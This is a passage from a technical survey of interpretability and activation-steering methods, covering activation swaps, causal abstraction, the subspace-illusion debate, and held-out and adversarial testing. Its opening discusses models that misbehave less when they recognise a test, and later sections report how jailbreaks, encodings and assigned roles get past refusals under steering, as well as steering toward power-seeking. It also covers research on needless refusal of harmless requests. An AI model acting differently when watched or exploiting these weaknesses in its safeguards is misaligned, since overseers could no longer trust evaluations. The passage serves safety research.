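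An evaluator therefore shouldn't treat the rate of misbehavior under steering as the rate in real use. The measured rate may be too high if steering also removes restraint the model would normally have, or too low if some awareness of being tested remains.

Realistic versions of the same tests could help distinguish these explanations. Suppose a model misbehaves in 0% of obvious tests and in 10% of matched situations that it doesn't recognize as tests. If steering works only by suppressing awareness, misbehavior should rise toward 10% in the obvious tests and stay about the same in the matched situations. If steering weakens restraint, misbehavior should rise in the matched situations too, perhaps to 18%. In Anthropic's financial-crime test, the model voiced little suspicion and steering added no misbehavior. That fits the awareness explanation, but the test differed from the honeypots in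 many other ways. In QwQ, refusals fell even when the model never voiced suspicion, which fits weakened restraint unless the model suspected a test without writing it down.

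## Counterfactual tests by swapping activations

Steering against evaluation awareness is hard to interpret partly because many changes to a model could make it misbehave more. Swapping activations tests a more specific prediction. Researchers take two inputs that differ in one variable and copy the part of the activation that supposedly carries this variable from one run into the other. Then they check whether the output changes to what it should be for the variable's new value. This is called an interchange intervention, a form of activation patching in which researchers know the correct output beforehand.

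Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, applied the test to GPT-2 Small. In a typical prompt, Mary and John go to a store, and the text stops just before naming the person who gets a bottle of milk from John. The model prefers "Mary" to "John" by a factor of about 33. Earlier work had found that it does this partly by tracking whether the repeated name came first or second. The researchers ran the model on the same text, but with John introduced before Mary, then moved the activation's component along a direction $v$ into the original run:

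$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{base}} + (v \cdot h_{\text{source}} - v \cdot h_{\text{base}})\,v$$

If $v$ carries the position of the repeated name, the model should now avoid the wrong name and answer "John".

In a related test, Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (*The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, 2026) exchanged one concept for another within a single run. For every token, they removed the component along a "red" direction and added the same amount along a "blue" one. If the two directions are perpendicular and an activation has components of 3 and 1 along them, it ends up with 0 and 4. Qwen then described a red rose as blue, in text that was still fluent and relevant. To pass this test, the model had to call the rose blue, not merely stop calling it red. Directions built from average activations worked consistently better than directions taken from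 probe weights, much as Sadeghi and Becker found when steering text models.

### Causal abstraction

A swap can also test a hypothesis about the whole computation. Suppose a network receives two pairs of objects and must output "true" when the objects match in both pairs or in neither. One algorithm checks whether the first pair matches, does the same for the second, and compares the two results. To test whether the network uses this algorithm, we copy the activations thought to carry the first result from a source run into a base run.

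| | Left pair equal? | Right pair equal? | Required output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base input: A, A, B, C | yes | no | no |
| Source input: D, E, F, F | no | yes | no |
| Base input with the source's left result | no | no | yes |

Both ordinary runs output "no", but the swap should produce "yes". An edit that simply copied the source's answer would fail.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. When the answer is yes or no, this share has to be compared with the roughly 50% that guessing would give. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) reports an accuracy of about 85% for a language model on a simple reasoning task, even on inputs unlike those used to find the variables.

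Geiger and colleagues developed the theory behind this measure for neural networks. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if some map translates the network's internal states into values of the algorithm's variables, and changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding part of the network.

The part of the model that corresponds to a variable in the algorithm is rarely a single neuron, so Geiger and colleagues also introduced distributed alignment search, which learns a subspace. The method multiplies the activation by an orthogonal matrix (in effect, a rotation) and assigns a few of the new coordinates to the variable. It then adjusts the matrix by gradient descent until swapping those coordinates produces the outputs the algorithm requires. Researchers measure the accuracy of these swaps on new examples.

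One coordinate may be enough for the position of a name. Makelov and colleagues learned a direction in GPT-2's activation after layer 8, and swapping along it changed the answer to the wrong name in 74.8% of cases. The learned direction had a cosine of 0.78 with a direction they found separately by looking for what most affects the attention heads that copy the name into the answer. That agreement is good evidence that the model itself uses the learned direction, because the second method didn't involve training for the desired output.

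### Necessity and sufficiency

Inserting a value into a component tests whether changing that component is enough to change the behavior, while ablating it tests whether the component is necessary for the behavior. The two tests can give different results, as two small circuits show.

Suppose an output is on whenever component A or component B is on. With both on, ablating A changes nothing, although A is part of the circuit. With both off, switching A on turns the output on. Now suppose the output is on only when both components are on. Ablating A then turns the output off, but switching A on while B is off does nothing.

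If ablating a component has no effect, that doesn't prove the component is unused. Another component may supply the same information, or later layers may make up for the loss through self-repair. The component may also contain parts whose effects cancel. If one part adds 3 to an answer's score and another subtracts 3, ablating the whole component leaves the score unchanged, while ablating either part alone would change it.

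A swap that has no effect is just as inconclusive. Wu and colleagues looked for the name-position variable in the individual attention heads of GPT-2's layer 8. Swapping any single head gave an accuracy of 0%, and swapping two heads that earlier work had singled out gave less than 20%. But when they swapped a subspace spanning all the heads, leaving out either of those two lowered the accuracy more than leaving out any other. The heads appear to carry the variable jointly, so swapping one head isn't enough to change the answer.

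Joshi and colleagues stress that a successful patch shows only that the component is sufficient for the behavior. Determining whether the component is necessary requires a separate test, and neither test rules out other components that would work equally well.

### The subspace illusion

Even a successful insertion can mislead if the swap itself creates the route by which the output changes. For example, a network's activation might have two numbers, the second of which is the output. If the activation is (−1, 0) on one input and (1, 0) on another, the output is 0 for both.

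We now replace the first run's component along $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ with the second run's. The components are $-1/\sqrt{2}$ and $1/\sqrt{2}$, so we add $\sqrt{2}\,v = (1, 1)$ to the first run's activation, (−1, 0). This gives (0, 1), and the output changes to 1.

| What we patch | Resulting activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First number | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second number | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Whole activation | (1, 0) | 0 |
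| Component along (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | 1 |

The swap changed the output through a number that is the same for both inputs. Makelov and colleagues call the first number's direction disconnected, because nothing downstream depends on it, and the second's dormant, because it could affect the output but stays constant on real inputs. Swapping along the diagonal direction picks up the difference between the runs from the disconnected part and adds some of it to the dormant part. Neither input produces an activation like (0, 1).

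They found the same pattern in GPT-2's layer-8 MLP. This layer computes 3,072 numbers and multiplies them by a matrix to produce the 768 that it adds to the activation, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its internal state are disconnected. They learned a direction in this internal state, swapped activations along it, and repeated the swap after removing the direction's disconnected part. They measured the percentage of the model's preference for the right name, in log-odds, that each swap removed. At 100%, the model has no preference on average, and above 100% it prefers the wrong name.

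| What they swapped | Inside the layer-8 MLP | In the activation after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Everything at that location | −8% | 123.6% |

In the activation after layer 8, all three swaps have similar effects. No direction there is strictly disconnected, so the researchers removed the part that three important attention heads don't use. In the MLP, most of the effect depends on the part that no later component uses, and swapping the entire MLP state makes the model slightly more confident of the right name. The MLP's output hardly distinguished the two name orders before the swap but distinguished them strongly, in the opposite direction, afterward, so the swap had pushed the output outside its normal range.

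The most telling check replaced the MLP's weights with random ones. The search still found a direction, and its effect was even stronger. Since the search succeeds even in a layer that has learned nothing, its success can't be evidence that the trained layer learned to represent the position of a name.

Makelov and colleagues expect such directions to exist in most MLP layers that lie between two components whose communication bypasses the layer. They recommend searching the full activation between layers. Earlier components can affect later ones at the same token only through this activation.

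### Is it an illusion?

Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion". They argue that a faithful representation can also have a disconnected part, because training doesn't force activations to vary only along directions that affect later components. If so, testing explanations by removing the disconnected part would rule out good ones as well as bad ones.

Wu and colleagues use an example from Makelov and colleagues, a network that copies its input $x$ to the activation $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs twice the second number plus the third. The third number is the obvious carrier of the input. Patching it from a run with $x = 5$ into a run with $x = 1$ changes the output from 1 to 5. When Wu and colleagues remove the disconnected part of the third number's direction and patch again, the output is only 1.8, so the third number seems to fail the check.

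But removing the disconnected part shortens the vector, and the patching formula requires a vector of length 1. If we rescale it, the patch changes the output to 5 again. Wu and colleagues state that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger, which is wrong in this example. This doesn't vindicate the check, because the illusory direction also gives 5 after the same removal and rescaling. The network's output depends on a single direction, so removing the disconnected part leaves that direction whichever one we start with. The check is more informative for GPT-2's MLP, whose output has 768 dimensions.

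Some of their other objections are stronger. The direction in the MLP made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. A large percentage change in log-odds can also have little effect on what the model does. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the model's preference for that name halves, but its answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues defend the measure because a model often combines several components, and three components that each remove half of a preference would together reverse it.

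Makelov and colleagues also tested factual recall, learning a separate direction for each pair of facts, such as the locations of two landmarks. Wu and colleagues object that a direction trained on one pair only has to make the model return the source's answer, and that any network can be made to do this. The criticism applies less to the name experiment, because its test sentences used different names, objects and templates from the training sentences.

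Wu and colleagues repeated the search and, like Makelov and colleagues, found about 70% accuracy in the activation after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP. The two sides disagree about whether the weak MLP direction is a misleading artifact or a real but unimportant fact about the network's geometry. Makelov and colleagues concede that in the small copying network, a rotation of the activation turns the illusory direction into the natural one. Calling the direction in GPT-2 illusory assumes that MLP layers and attention heads are meaningful units. But the tests that swapped the whole MLP and used random weights are enough reason to discount the direction when studying what the model does on ordinary inputs.

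### Different vectors with the same effect

Several explanations may fit the evidence from steering or swapping equally well. This is the problem of identifiability, and the explanations that fit equally well form an equivalence class. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetized, that look and weigh the same and can be told apart only with a magnet. Similarly, if sentiment and topic always change together in a dataset, no amount of that data is enough to separate a sentiment direction from a topic direction.

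*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* argues that steering vectors aren't identifiable from behavior. For a small push, the change in the output scores is approximately $\alpha J v$, where the matrix $J$ contains the sensitivity of each score to each number in the activation. If $J v_0 = 0$, then

$$J(v + v_0) = Jv,$$

so $v$ and $v + v_0$ steer equally well. In the two-number network above, (0, 1) and (1, 1) both raise the output by 1.

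A swap does distinguish them. Swapping along (0, 1) changes nothing, while swapping along (1, 1) changes the output. This is because a swap uses the direction both to measure how two runs differ and to write that difference into the activation, whereas steering uses it only for writing. A component that is harmless in a steering vector can therefore produce the illusion in a swap.

The argument is sound where such a $v_0$ exists, but the same $v_0$ has to work for every prompt. In GPT-2, Makelov and colleagues found no direction in the activation after layer 8 that all later components ignore. The paper on steering vectors estimates the number of inert directions from how little activations vary along them. Low variation doesn't show that a direction is inert, because activations also barely vary along a dormant direction, which can still change the output.

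The experiments support the narrower conclusion that adding perpendicular vectors barely changed the trait ratings but did change the models' outputs. When the researchers added a perpendicular vector as long as the steering vector, the next-token scores moved 85–105% as far as they did with steering in Qwen, and 54–84% as far in Llama.

The paper instead emphasizes that these changes were smaller than those from replacing the steering vector with a random one. Geometry predicts this. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 moves the activation by 1, while replacing a unit vector with a nearly perpendicular one moves it by about $\sqrt{2}$. If the model were equally sensitive to all directions, the ratio would be about 0.71, and the measured ratios in Qwen were 0.67–0.73.

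In another comparison, two sentiment vectors for Llama led to similar sentiment ratings even though they pointed in largely opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.54. The ratings would also be similar if neither vector changed sentiment, and this comparison had no unsteered text to rule that out. The experiments do show that a trait rating isn't enough to single out one vector. It is less clear how different vectors with similar ratings can be.

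### Maps that can fit any algorithm

Swap tests can fail to identify which algorithm a network uses, and this problem gets worse as the map between network and algorithm becomes more flexible. Searches for this map usually allow only linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction also permits non-linear ones. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without the linear restriction, any algorithm for a task can be mapped onto any network that solves it, for swaps whose values come from real inputs.

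The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, as texts can, and that no layer loses information about the input. It also assumes that every output is reachable from every layer, and that the network has enough neurons in the right order to match the algorithm's steps. Intuitively, if an activation identifies its input exactly, a flexible map can recover the input and compute any variable the algorithm uses. After the swap, the map can supply an activation that produces the required output. The map therefore carries out the algorithm's steps, while the network only stores the input and produces the output.

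Sutter and colleagues tested this on the Pythia models, with an algorithm for the task of completing a sentence with the right name. With a small reversible neural network as the map, they reached an interchange accuracy of 100% in models with random weights. They could also align the algorithm with the two smallest trained models, which can't do the task. In the largest model they tested, with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer map had nearly perfect accuracy throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. Linear maps, by contrast, became more accurate roughly as the model got better at the task.

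The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, not that researchers can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. In the experiments, one algorithm stayed near 50% even with a flexible map. But the perfect scores came from held-out examples, so testing on new sentences of the same kind isn't enough protection.

Running the same search on an untrained copy of the network is a more useful control. If a map reaches 95% accuracy in the trained model and 55% in the untrained one, much of its accuracy depends on what the model learned. If it reaches 100% in both, the result is not evidence of anything the model learned. Hewitt and Liang's random tags serve the same purpose for probes. Restricting the search to linear maps also helps, but it assumes that the model represents the variable linearly, and networks represent some concepts nonlinearly.

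### Where a fact is and where to edit it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested the seemingly natural idea that researchers should change a fact by editing the layer that carries it. They used 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters.

They located each fact by causal tracing, which measures how much of an answer's lost probability returns when a layer's original activations are restored. For example, a model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the location of the Space Needle. Adding noise to the words "Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. If restoring the original activations of a few neighboring MLP layers raises it to 0.46, those layers have recovered about half of what was lost.

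Facts were edited with ROME, a method that slightly changes one MLP layer's weights so that the model gives a chosen false answer. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between the tracing result and edit success was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

Those last figures partly reflect how easy the edits were. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so tracing had little variation left to explain. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. There, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, but tracing still added at most 3.2 points. Tracing helped most when the edit had to restore the right answer to a noisy prompt, which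 is nearly the same task as tracing.

Tracing finds where a normal run carries the information, while an edit can work anywhere a change can override it. Suppose layer 16 adds 4 to the score for "Paris", and an edit makes layer 6 add 10 to the score for "Rome". The model now outputs "Rome", even though layer 16 still stores the fact and layer 6 never did.

Makelov and colleagues offer a possible explanation for why ROME succeeds in layers that don't hold the fact. In a range of middle layers of GPT-2 XL, they closely approximated ROME's edits with changes along a single direction inside the MLP. When they removed the disconnected part of those directions, the edits had almost no effect. ROME may therefore work through dormant directions. This isn't a problem for someone who only wants to change the answer, but it does mean that a successful edit isn't enough to show where the fact is stored.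 The same caution applies to a layer where honesty steering works well.

### Can anyone verify a counterfactual claim?

Researchers can check a claim about how a particular edit would change a model's response to a prompt by rerunning the prompt with the edit. Joshi and colleagues are therefore too pessimistic about such claims when they maintain that what a model would have done on a particular prompt is largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. Checking is harder when the edit is supposed to stand for something else, such as a judgment that the request is harmful.

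A swap test can supply the missing supervision if researchers can write the counterfactual input. For example, they can run GPT-2 with the names reversed and compare both its internal state and its answer with those of the patched run. Joshi and colleagues ask whether anyone can construct tasks where an intervention and the true counterfactual provably differ. The two-number network comes close, since patching along the diagonal gives an output of 1, but the input that really has the other value gives 0.

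*SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to image classifiers. It tests whether an edit has removed a concept only on artificial pairs of the same image with and without the concept. After the edit, the classifier should do as well on the image with the concept as on the one without it. Natural photographs don't come in such pairs, so on those it tests only whether a direction detects the concept and whether removing it harms performance on images that never contained the concept.

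Honesty is harder to test this way because no rewrite of a prompt changes only the model's honesty. A prompt that pressures a model to lie differs from a neutral prompt in wording, topic and what it asks for. Joshi and colleagues are largely right about concepts like this. An edit can make a model answer truthfully, but researchers have no independent run that shows what the same model would have done if it had been honest.

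Sycophancy is easier to test because researchers can control which answer the user favors. Suppose the user in the base prompt favors A and the model gives in and answers A. In the source prompt, the user favors B but the model answers C. If a direction carries the user's preference, replacing its value in the base prompt with its value from the source prompt should make the model answer B. If the swap transferred the source's answer instead, the model would answer C. If it only disturbed the model generally, there would be no particular reason to expect B.

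## Held-out and adversarial tests, and unwanted side effects

A sycophancy direction that passes a swap test on the researchers' prompts may still fail on users' prompts, which differ in topic, wording and length. Some users will also try to undo the intervention. Researchers therefore test an intervention on held-out inputs, which they did not use to build or tune it.

### Degrees of being held out

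An input can be new in several ways, and each tests something different. The examples here use a steering vector meant to make a model more honest.

| What is new | Example | Explanation that a pass makes less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Other questions from the same collection | The vector or its settings fit those particular questions |
| Wording | The same questions, rephrased or translated | The effect depends on certain phrases |
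| Dataset | Questions that another team wrote | The effect depends on quirks of one collection |
| Task format | Free text in place of multiple choice | The vector controls answer letters |
| Length | The tenth turn of a conversation | The effect fades, or damage builds up |
| Intent | Inputs that someone wrote to defeat the vector | The effect holds only when nobody resists it |

An intervention can pass one of these tests and fail another. In Raj's experiments, gains on multiple-choice questions carried over almost perfectly to new questions, but only one of three behaviors changed as intended in free-text responses.

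New items also have to differ in substance from the old ones. If a dataset contains five versions of each question, a random split puts some versions of nearly every question on both sides. The team should keep all versions of a question on the same side of the split.

### Selection bias

Suppose a team tests a steering vector that has no effect, trying 40 combinations of layer and strength on 100 prompts that the model answers honestly half the time. Each setting's measured rate has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5/100}$, or 5 percentage points. The largest of 40 independent draws from a normal distribution averages 2.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the best setting scores about 50 + 2.16 × 5 = 61%, and the team would report an 11-point improvement.

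Trying more settings raises this bias slowly, to about 13 points for 100 settings, and using more prompts lowers it, to 3.4 points for 40 settings and 1,000 prompts. In practice, the settings' scores aren't independent, because neighboring strengths produce similar answers. If every pair of settings has scores with a correlation of 0.5, the bias is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-0.5}$, which reduces it from 10.8 points to 7.6.

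To remove the bias, the team picks the best setting on one set of prompts and tests only that setting on another. If the setting has no real effect, its expected score on the second set is 50%. A score of 61% there would be evidence of a real effect, even though we'd expect the winner to score that on the first set by chance alone. The team can use the second set only once, because if it adjusts the vector after a poor result and tests again, it is using that set for selection too.

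Forty settings is a realistic number. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) searched every second layer in the middle of each model and whole-number strengths from −3 to 3, about 50 settings for a 32-layer model, and chose among them using validation data. In their evaluation suite SteerScope, Yang and colleagues chose each method's strength on the same prompts they used to evaluate it, and they acknowledge that this may make the results somewhat optimistic. The bias is probably small, because they chose one strength per method for hundreds of concepts together. It also favors methods with an adjustable strength over plain prompting, which has none, but prompting still performed better.

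### Steering against needless refusal

Models trained to refuse harmful requests also refuse some harmless ones, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. Goyal and Daumé III, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026), steered four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters to refuse less of this kind. They looked for three kinds of specificity:

- *General*: fluency, knowledge and mathematics stay the same.
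- *Control*: a closely related behavior, here refusing harmful requests, stays the same.
- *Robust*: that related behavior also survives inputs designed to break it.

The researchers built vectors by five methods from 256 training examples and chose their strengths using 100 validation examples. They favored strengths at which the model answered harmless requests but not harmful ones. In the main version, the training data also included refusals of harmful requests, so that the vectors would preserve those refusals. To test robustness, the researchers combined each of 100 harmful requests with each of 25 known jailbreaks, producing 2,500 prompts.

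The table gives the results for the mean difference, before and after steering.

| Model | Harmless requests answered | Safe responses to plain harmful requests | Safe responses when a jailbreak is added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 84% → 92% | 97% → 93% | 55% → 27% |
| Qwen 7B | 84% → 94% | 88% → 86% | 60% → 44% |
| Llama 3B | 68% → 100% | 95% → 87% | 92% → 77% |
| Gemma 2B | 63% → 81% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 44% |

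A team that stopped after the second column of percentages would have seen modest safety losses in the Llama models and little or none in the others. With jailbreaks, safety fell in all 20 combinations of model and method, by 5 to 30 percentage points. The 2,500 prompts reuse 25 jailbreaks, so they amount to far fewer independent prompts. The smallest drops are therefore uncertain, but the overall decline is clear.

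Part of the contrast is a ceiling effect. Suppose the refusal scores for each set of requests are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the model refuses when the score is above zero. For Llama 8B, the drop from 97% to 93% on plain requests then corresponds to lowering every score by 0.4. The same shift would lower refusals of jailbroken requests from 55% to 39%, because many more of them score close to zero. This accounts for 16 points of the 28-point drop. The vector therefore seems to weaken refusal in general, though the effect is hard to see on plain requests, and to weaken it further when a jailbreak is present.

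Goyal and Daumé III suggest a reason for the rest. Jailbreaks disguise harmful requests, and in a two-dimensional plot of Qwen's activations, the disguised requests lie near harmless ones. A vector that makes the model comply with requests in that region will also make it comply with the disguised ones. The plot keeps only two of several thousand dimensions, so it is weak evidence for this explanation, which the researchers didn't test by intervening.

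### Removing the safety cost

Steering can weaken refusal even when its target is unrelated to refusal. Li and Kasneci steered three models toward corrigibility (accepting correction), power-seeking and self-awareness, and measured how often jailbreaks succeeded. They then tried to restore safety without losing the intended effect by removing one direction from each steering vector.

Li and Kasneci used gradient descent to learn which direction to ablate, rather than choosing the obvious one, the known refusal direction. The training rewarded refusal of harmful prompts, but required that output on prompts about the target behavior stay close to the output with the original vector, and that refusals of harmless prompts not rise. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded, averaged over the three behaviors and seven attack scenarios.

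| | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Known refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

On average, the repaired vectors had 88% to 113% of the original effect on the target behavior. Most of the loss of safety could therefore be avoided without giving up much of that effect, at least for these behaviors, which Li and Kasneci chose because they were the easiest to steer.

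When the researchers dropped both constraints for one vector in Llama, attacks succeeded slightly less often than without steering, and this version would have ranked first in a test that measured only attacks. But refusals of harmless prompts rose by 50 percentage points, and the target behavior fell below its unsteered level.

### A fixed test and an adaptive tester

Li and Kasneci learned the direction from plain harmful requests and three fixed jailbreak templates, then tested it on three further attacks that search for a prompt that works. The repair carried over to these attacks. Across all models, strengths and attacks, the repaired vectors never raised the attack success rate by more than 4.6 points over the unsteered model. This is much better evidence than another test on the same templates would be, but its strength depends on which model the attacks searched against. If they searched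 against the unsteered model, the resulting prompts are just another fixed set when used to test the repaired vector. An adaptive test would search for prompts with that vector switched on.

The two kinds of test measure different quantities. Let $s(x, a)$ be 1 if variant $a$ of request $x$ gets past the intervention and 0 if it doesn't. A fixed set estimates the average of $s$ over variants that someone chose beforehand. An adaptive tester chooses the variant after seeing how the model responds, and so aims for

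$$\text{average over } x \text{ of } \max_a s(x, a).$$

Suppose each prompt variant has an independent 2% chance of getting past the intervention. The intervention then has a 13% chance of a perfect score on a fixed set of 100 prompts, but someone who tries 200 variants of a single request succeeds with probability $1 - 0.98^{200}$, or 98%. Real variants aren't independent, and some requests may have no variant that works, which would lower the 98%. But a real tester learns from each failure instead of guessing at random, which would raise it.

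A fixed test set also stops being held out once a team uses it for selection, for example by adjusting a vector until it passes a public list of jailbreaks. Goyal and Daumé III raise a similar worry that vectors tuned on jailbreak prompts may not hold up against new attacks. An adaptive test that finds no failures is evidence only about testers with similar skill, access and patience, so the report should include the number of attempts and what the tester knew about the intervention.

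### Side effects across many behaviors

Refusal is only one of the behaviors that steering can disturb. Siu and colleagues measured the effects of steering on 18 datasets, which they group into nine areas such as bias, reasoning and moral judgment. They applied five methods to three models, with three kinds of target: removing refusal, reducing hallucination and reducing bias. For the target, they computed the share of the remaining gap that steering closed, so an improvement from 80% to 90% counts as 50%. For everything else, they computed what they call entanglement:

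$$\text{entanglement} = \sqrt{\text{average of (change in score)}^2}.$$

Squaring gives large changes more weight. Changes of 0, 0, 0 and 20 points give an entanglement of 10, while four changes of 5 points give 5. Squaring also treats improvements and losses alike and prevents random errors from canceling out. If steering had no side effects but each measured change had a typical error of 3 points, entanglement would still be about 3, so small values are hard to interpret.

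The larger changes are clear enough. Social behaviors such as sycophancy were the most fragile, with losses of up to 76%. Removing refusal lowered scores on everyday moral judgment by up to 26%. Steering against hallucination moved political answers by up to 25% to the right in one model and 28% to the left in another. Reasoning hardly changed, so the usual check on general ability would have missed most of these effects. Without the KL limit on neutral text, entanglement often more than doubled.

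Two methods with the same target can have opposite side effects. In Llama-3.1-8B, contrastive activation addition and a method based on principal components both reduced unsupported claims. But contrastive activation addition made the model contradict a supplied text more often, while the method based on principal components made it do so less often. Because the two vectors targeted the same concept but had different side effects, at least some of those effects must come from whatever else each vector contains.

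Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two Gemma-2 models with 15 metrics. No steering method made the models express the target concept more strongly than prompting did without also causing more side effects. Side effects were scored as an equally weighted average of eleven measures, so a different weighting could change close comparisons. One of the strongest steering methods, a learned vector whose strength varies from token to token, raised the concept score by 1.30 on a scale of 0 to 2 in the larger model, with side effects of 0.12 on the normalized scale.

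The same study shows why a held-out test should measure side effects as well as the target. The researchers chose steering strengths on English prompts, then tested them on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table shows how three methods changed the smaller model's results relative to the unsteered model in the same language.

| Method | Gain in concept score, English → other | Loss of relevance, English → other | Loss of fluency, English → other |
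|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 → 1.03 | 0.11 → 0.20 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Mean difference | 0.31 → 0.31 | 0.27 → 0.61 | 0.26 → 0.58 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 → 0.67 | 0.32 → 0.56 | 0.21 → 0.40 |

The mean difference transferred perfectly to the new languages on the concept score, but its damage to relevance and fluency more than doubled. Of the 13 methods that had a clear effect in English, 11 reduced relevance more in the new languages.

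A summary score can hide a side effect even on familiar prompts. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* examines steering meant to reduce social bias in pretrained and fine-tuned models. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in the pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in the fine-tuned ones. For example, suppose a model gives 40% stereotyped, 40% unstereotyped and 20% unrelated answers. If steering replaces three quarters of the unrelated answers with equal numbers of stereotyped and unstereotyped ones, both kinds rise from 40% to 47.5%. A score that counts only unstereotyped answers would improve, even though stereotyped answers had also become more common.

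### Stress tests need an unsteered baseline

A steering method has to keep working at one setting, because nobody will retune it for every prompt. In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) therefore chose one strength for each method on separate calibration data and kept it fixed. Each method then had to control the target behavior on ordinary prompts, cause little loss of general ability, and still control the behavior under stress. The stresses included an assigned role, a changed template, and an encoding that turns the prompt into a string of letters and digits.

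A summary of the refusal results covers two methods on four models. All eight combinations failed the first gate, and only one passed the third. For the third gate, the researchers divided the probability of the target answer under stress by its probability on ordinary prompts and took the worst case.

That ratio has no unsteered comparison, so the most dramatic result is hard to interpret. On encoded prompts, the target answer's probability was between 0.46 and 0.51 in all 16 results for hallucination and refusal. A model that couldn't read the question and had to guess between two options would give about the same probability. The result can't be attributed to steering unless the unsteered model does better on the same prompts.

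Weak steering also makes a high ratio easier to get. With contrastive activation addition, Llama-2-7B fell from 0.77 to 0.51 on refusal, a ratio of 0.66, and failed. Gemma-7B fell from 0.58 to 0.48, a ratio of 0.83, and passed. Both scores ended near chance, but Gemma's ratio was higher because its score started lower. Comparing the steering effect (the steered score minus the unsteered score) under both conditions would be better. Yang and colleagues measured retention across languages this way.

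The milder stresses are more informative about real use, and their effects were mixed. Assigning a role lowered the target probability on hallucination from 0.83 to 0.68 for one method in Llama-2-7B, but raised it on refusal from 0.75 to 0.88 in Llama-2-13B. These results also need an unsteered baseline, since a role can change refusals even without steering.

### Prompts that move the wrong way

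An average over held-out prompts can hide prompts on which steering backfires. If the effects on individual prompts are normally distributed with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, steering shifts behavior in the wrong direction on 31% of prompts. For a steering vector meant to prevent dangerous answers, those prompts may matter more than the average.

*Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) tested steering on 40 datasets and reported, for each one, how much the effect varied between examples and what share of examples moved the wrong way. The amount of variation was somewhat correlated between two models, which suggests that it depends partly on the dataset. If so, better examples might help where a different model wouldn't. Consistent with this, Braun later found that steering works better when pairs of examples differ in similar directions. Researchers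 should report the share of prompts that got worse and look at what those prompts have in common.

A model can also start to follow the steering and then recover. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five models to explain things such as how to calculate a probability, while steering them toward an unrelated sparse autoencoder feature. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B began to answer a probability question in terms of standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote that it had made a mistake and began a new answer, with the steering still on. An LLM judge gave the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75.

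Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of about 4,900 steered responses and improved its answer in 3.8%. The four smaller models improved theirs in under 1%. None of the 7,892 unsteered responses contained a restart. The researchers can't tell whether size explains the difference, since only one model showed the behavior often. They also counted only recoveries stated in the response.

Much of the recovery seems to be a reaction to text the model has already written. When the researchers gave the unsteered model an answer that began off topic, it corrected itself in 7–13.5% of cases, compared with 2–3% for the steered model. But the text doesn't explain all of the recovery. The steered model's answers improved 2.1 times as much after its own correction as when it continued from an on-topic passage of the same length. Setting 26 related features to zero reduced successful recoveries from 3.8% to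 2.8%, while setting random features to zero had no such effect.

Unlike self-repair, this kind of recovery takes many tokens, so a test that stops after the first sentence wouldn't detect it. It also depends on the prompt. An instruction to get back on track after going off topic raised the share of responses with a restart to 31.7%. All these experiments used irrelevant features, and it isn't known whether models would resist steering toward honesty in the same way.

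### Is held-out success enough?

Researchers disagree about what more they need once an intervention has passed good held-out tests. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind argues for judging work on model internals by proxy tasks, which are objective tasks where success is evidence of progress toward a goal that matters. The team regrets spending much of 2024 improving how accurately sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations, because it couldn't tell what a given error meant. It learned more from trying to use the autoencoders. For example, it had expected probes built on sparse features to perform better on new kinds of data, but they mostly didn't.

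On the pragmatic view, a vector that makes a model more honest on every test that resembles its future use has succeeded, whatever the explanation. Probe scores and attention scores have repeatedly failed to predict what models do, which is strong evidence for relying on behavior instead. Li and Kasneci's repair also supports this view. The known mechanism suggested removing the refusal direction, but this achieved little in two of three models. A direction learned from the desired results worked in all three and carried over to new attacks.

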